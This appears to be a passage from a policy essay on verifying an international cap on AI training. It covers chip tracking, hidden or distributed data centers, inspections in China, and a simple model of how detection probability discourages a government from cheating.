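Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 or more chips if nobody is hiding them. If a government is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected. Such a site could exceed MIRI's cap within days and the higher cap within a year, so taking six years to find it, as it took to locate the CFC-11 emissions, would be much too slow.

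Counting chips where they are made is more promising than searching for buildings. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer look. New chips are easier to follow because very few companies can make them. But China is building up its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

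A cheat could also spread training over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that its draft treaty left this possible in practice, because each site could stay below the size at which owners must register it. MIRI now also counts the chips' memory toward that size. It estimates that this change would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites, tens of thousands in all, with technicians visiting each one. The estimate comes from MIRI's own simulation of training at scales nobody has tried, but so many people seem unlikely to keep a secret.

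A ban on AI research would be far harder to check than a cap on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could find every cluster that small. The paper lists 28 ways to check such a ban. It puts whistleblowers first among the ways to detect secret projects, and suggests offering them and their families asylum. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would still be taking an enormous risk. If AI systems do most of the research, there will also be fewer people who could report it.

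### China and inspections

The Chinese government has apparently never said publicly whether it would let foreign inspectors into its AI data centers, so outsiders have to infer its position from related cases.

The most encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has joined. Any member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, and the inspected country may not refuse. But Scher notes that no country has ever used this right, so nobody knows whether China would honor it. The Chinese scientists who signed the Venice statement supported research on verification.

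Other evidence is less encouraging. Beijing has long resisted nuclear arms talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, as the National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020* reports. The Chinese experts who worry about spying during joint tests would presumably object to inspections too. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking the location of exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its chips. Beijing would probably be more willing to accept equipment that its own engineers had helped design than American devices inside American chips.

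Inspections would be awkward for Washington too, since Chinese inspectors would have to enter OpenAI's and Anthropic's data centers. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticizes a detailed plan for a US–China deal on these grounds. Even perfect verification wouldn't settle who keeps the lead or who may inspect sites with military links.

### How much sincerity would still matter

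Hawks who call China's safety talk strategic signaling worry that an insincere government would cheat. But in the earlier model, even an insincere government complied when the punishment it expected outweighed the gain from cheating. Good verification makes compliance more likely by raising p, the chance that cheating is discovered.

Using several methods can raise p considerably. If each of three independent methods has a 40% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A state that runs the whole operation might defeat several methods at once, so the true figure would be lower.

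Other governments may detect a violation without being able to prove it, however, as the dispute over the 2020 nuclear test shows. If the evidence is strong enough to justify punishment only a quarter of the time, the useful value of p falls from 0.78 to about 0.2. With the earlier invented values of 40 for the punishment and 10 for the gain, the expected loss is then only 8, so a government with no fear of AI would cheat. Negotiators could raise p again by defining violations precisely, which the test-ban treaty failed to do for explosions, and by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would go further and let its governing council switch off chips remotely if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing.

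China's sincerity would therefore matter fairly little for a high cap on training in large data centers, once inspectors were in place and both governments were willing to punish violations. It would matter more for a cap as low as MIRI's, which a hidden site could exceed within days, and most for a ban on AI research.

Admitting inspectors would also be a credible sign of Beijing's sincerity, because it means giving up secrecy month after month. A refusal would be harder to interpret, since Beijing might be refusing more from fear of espionage than from a wish to cheat. Washington could make a refusal easier to interpret by offering to open an American data center to inspectors first.
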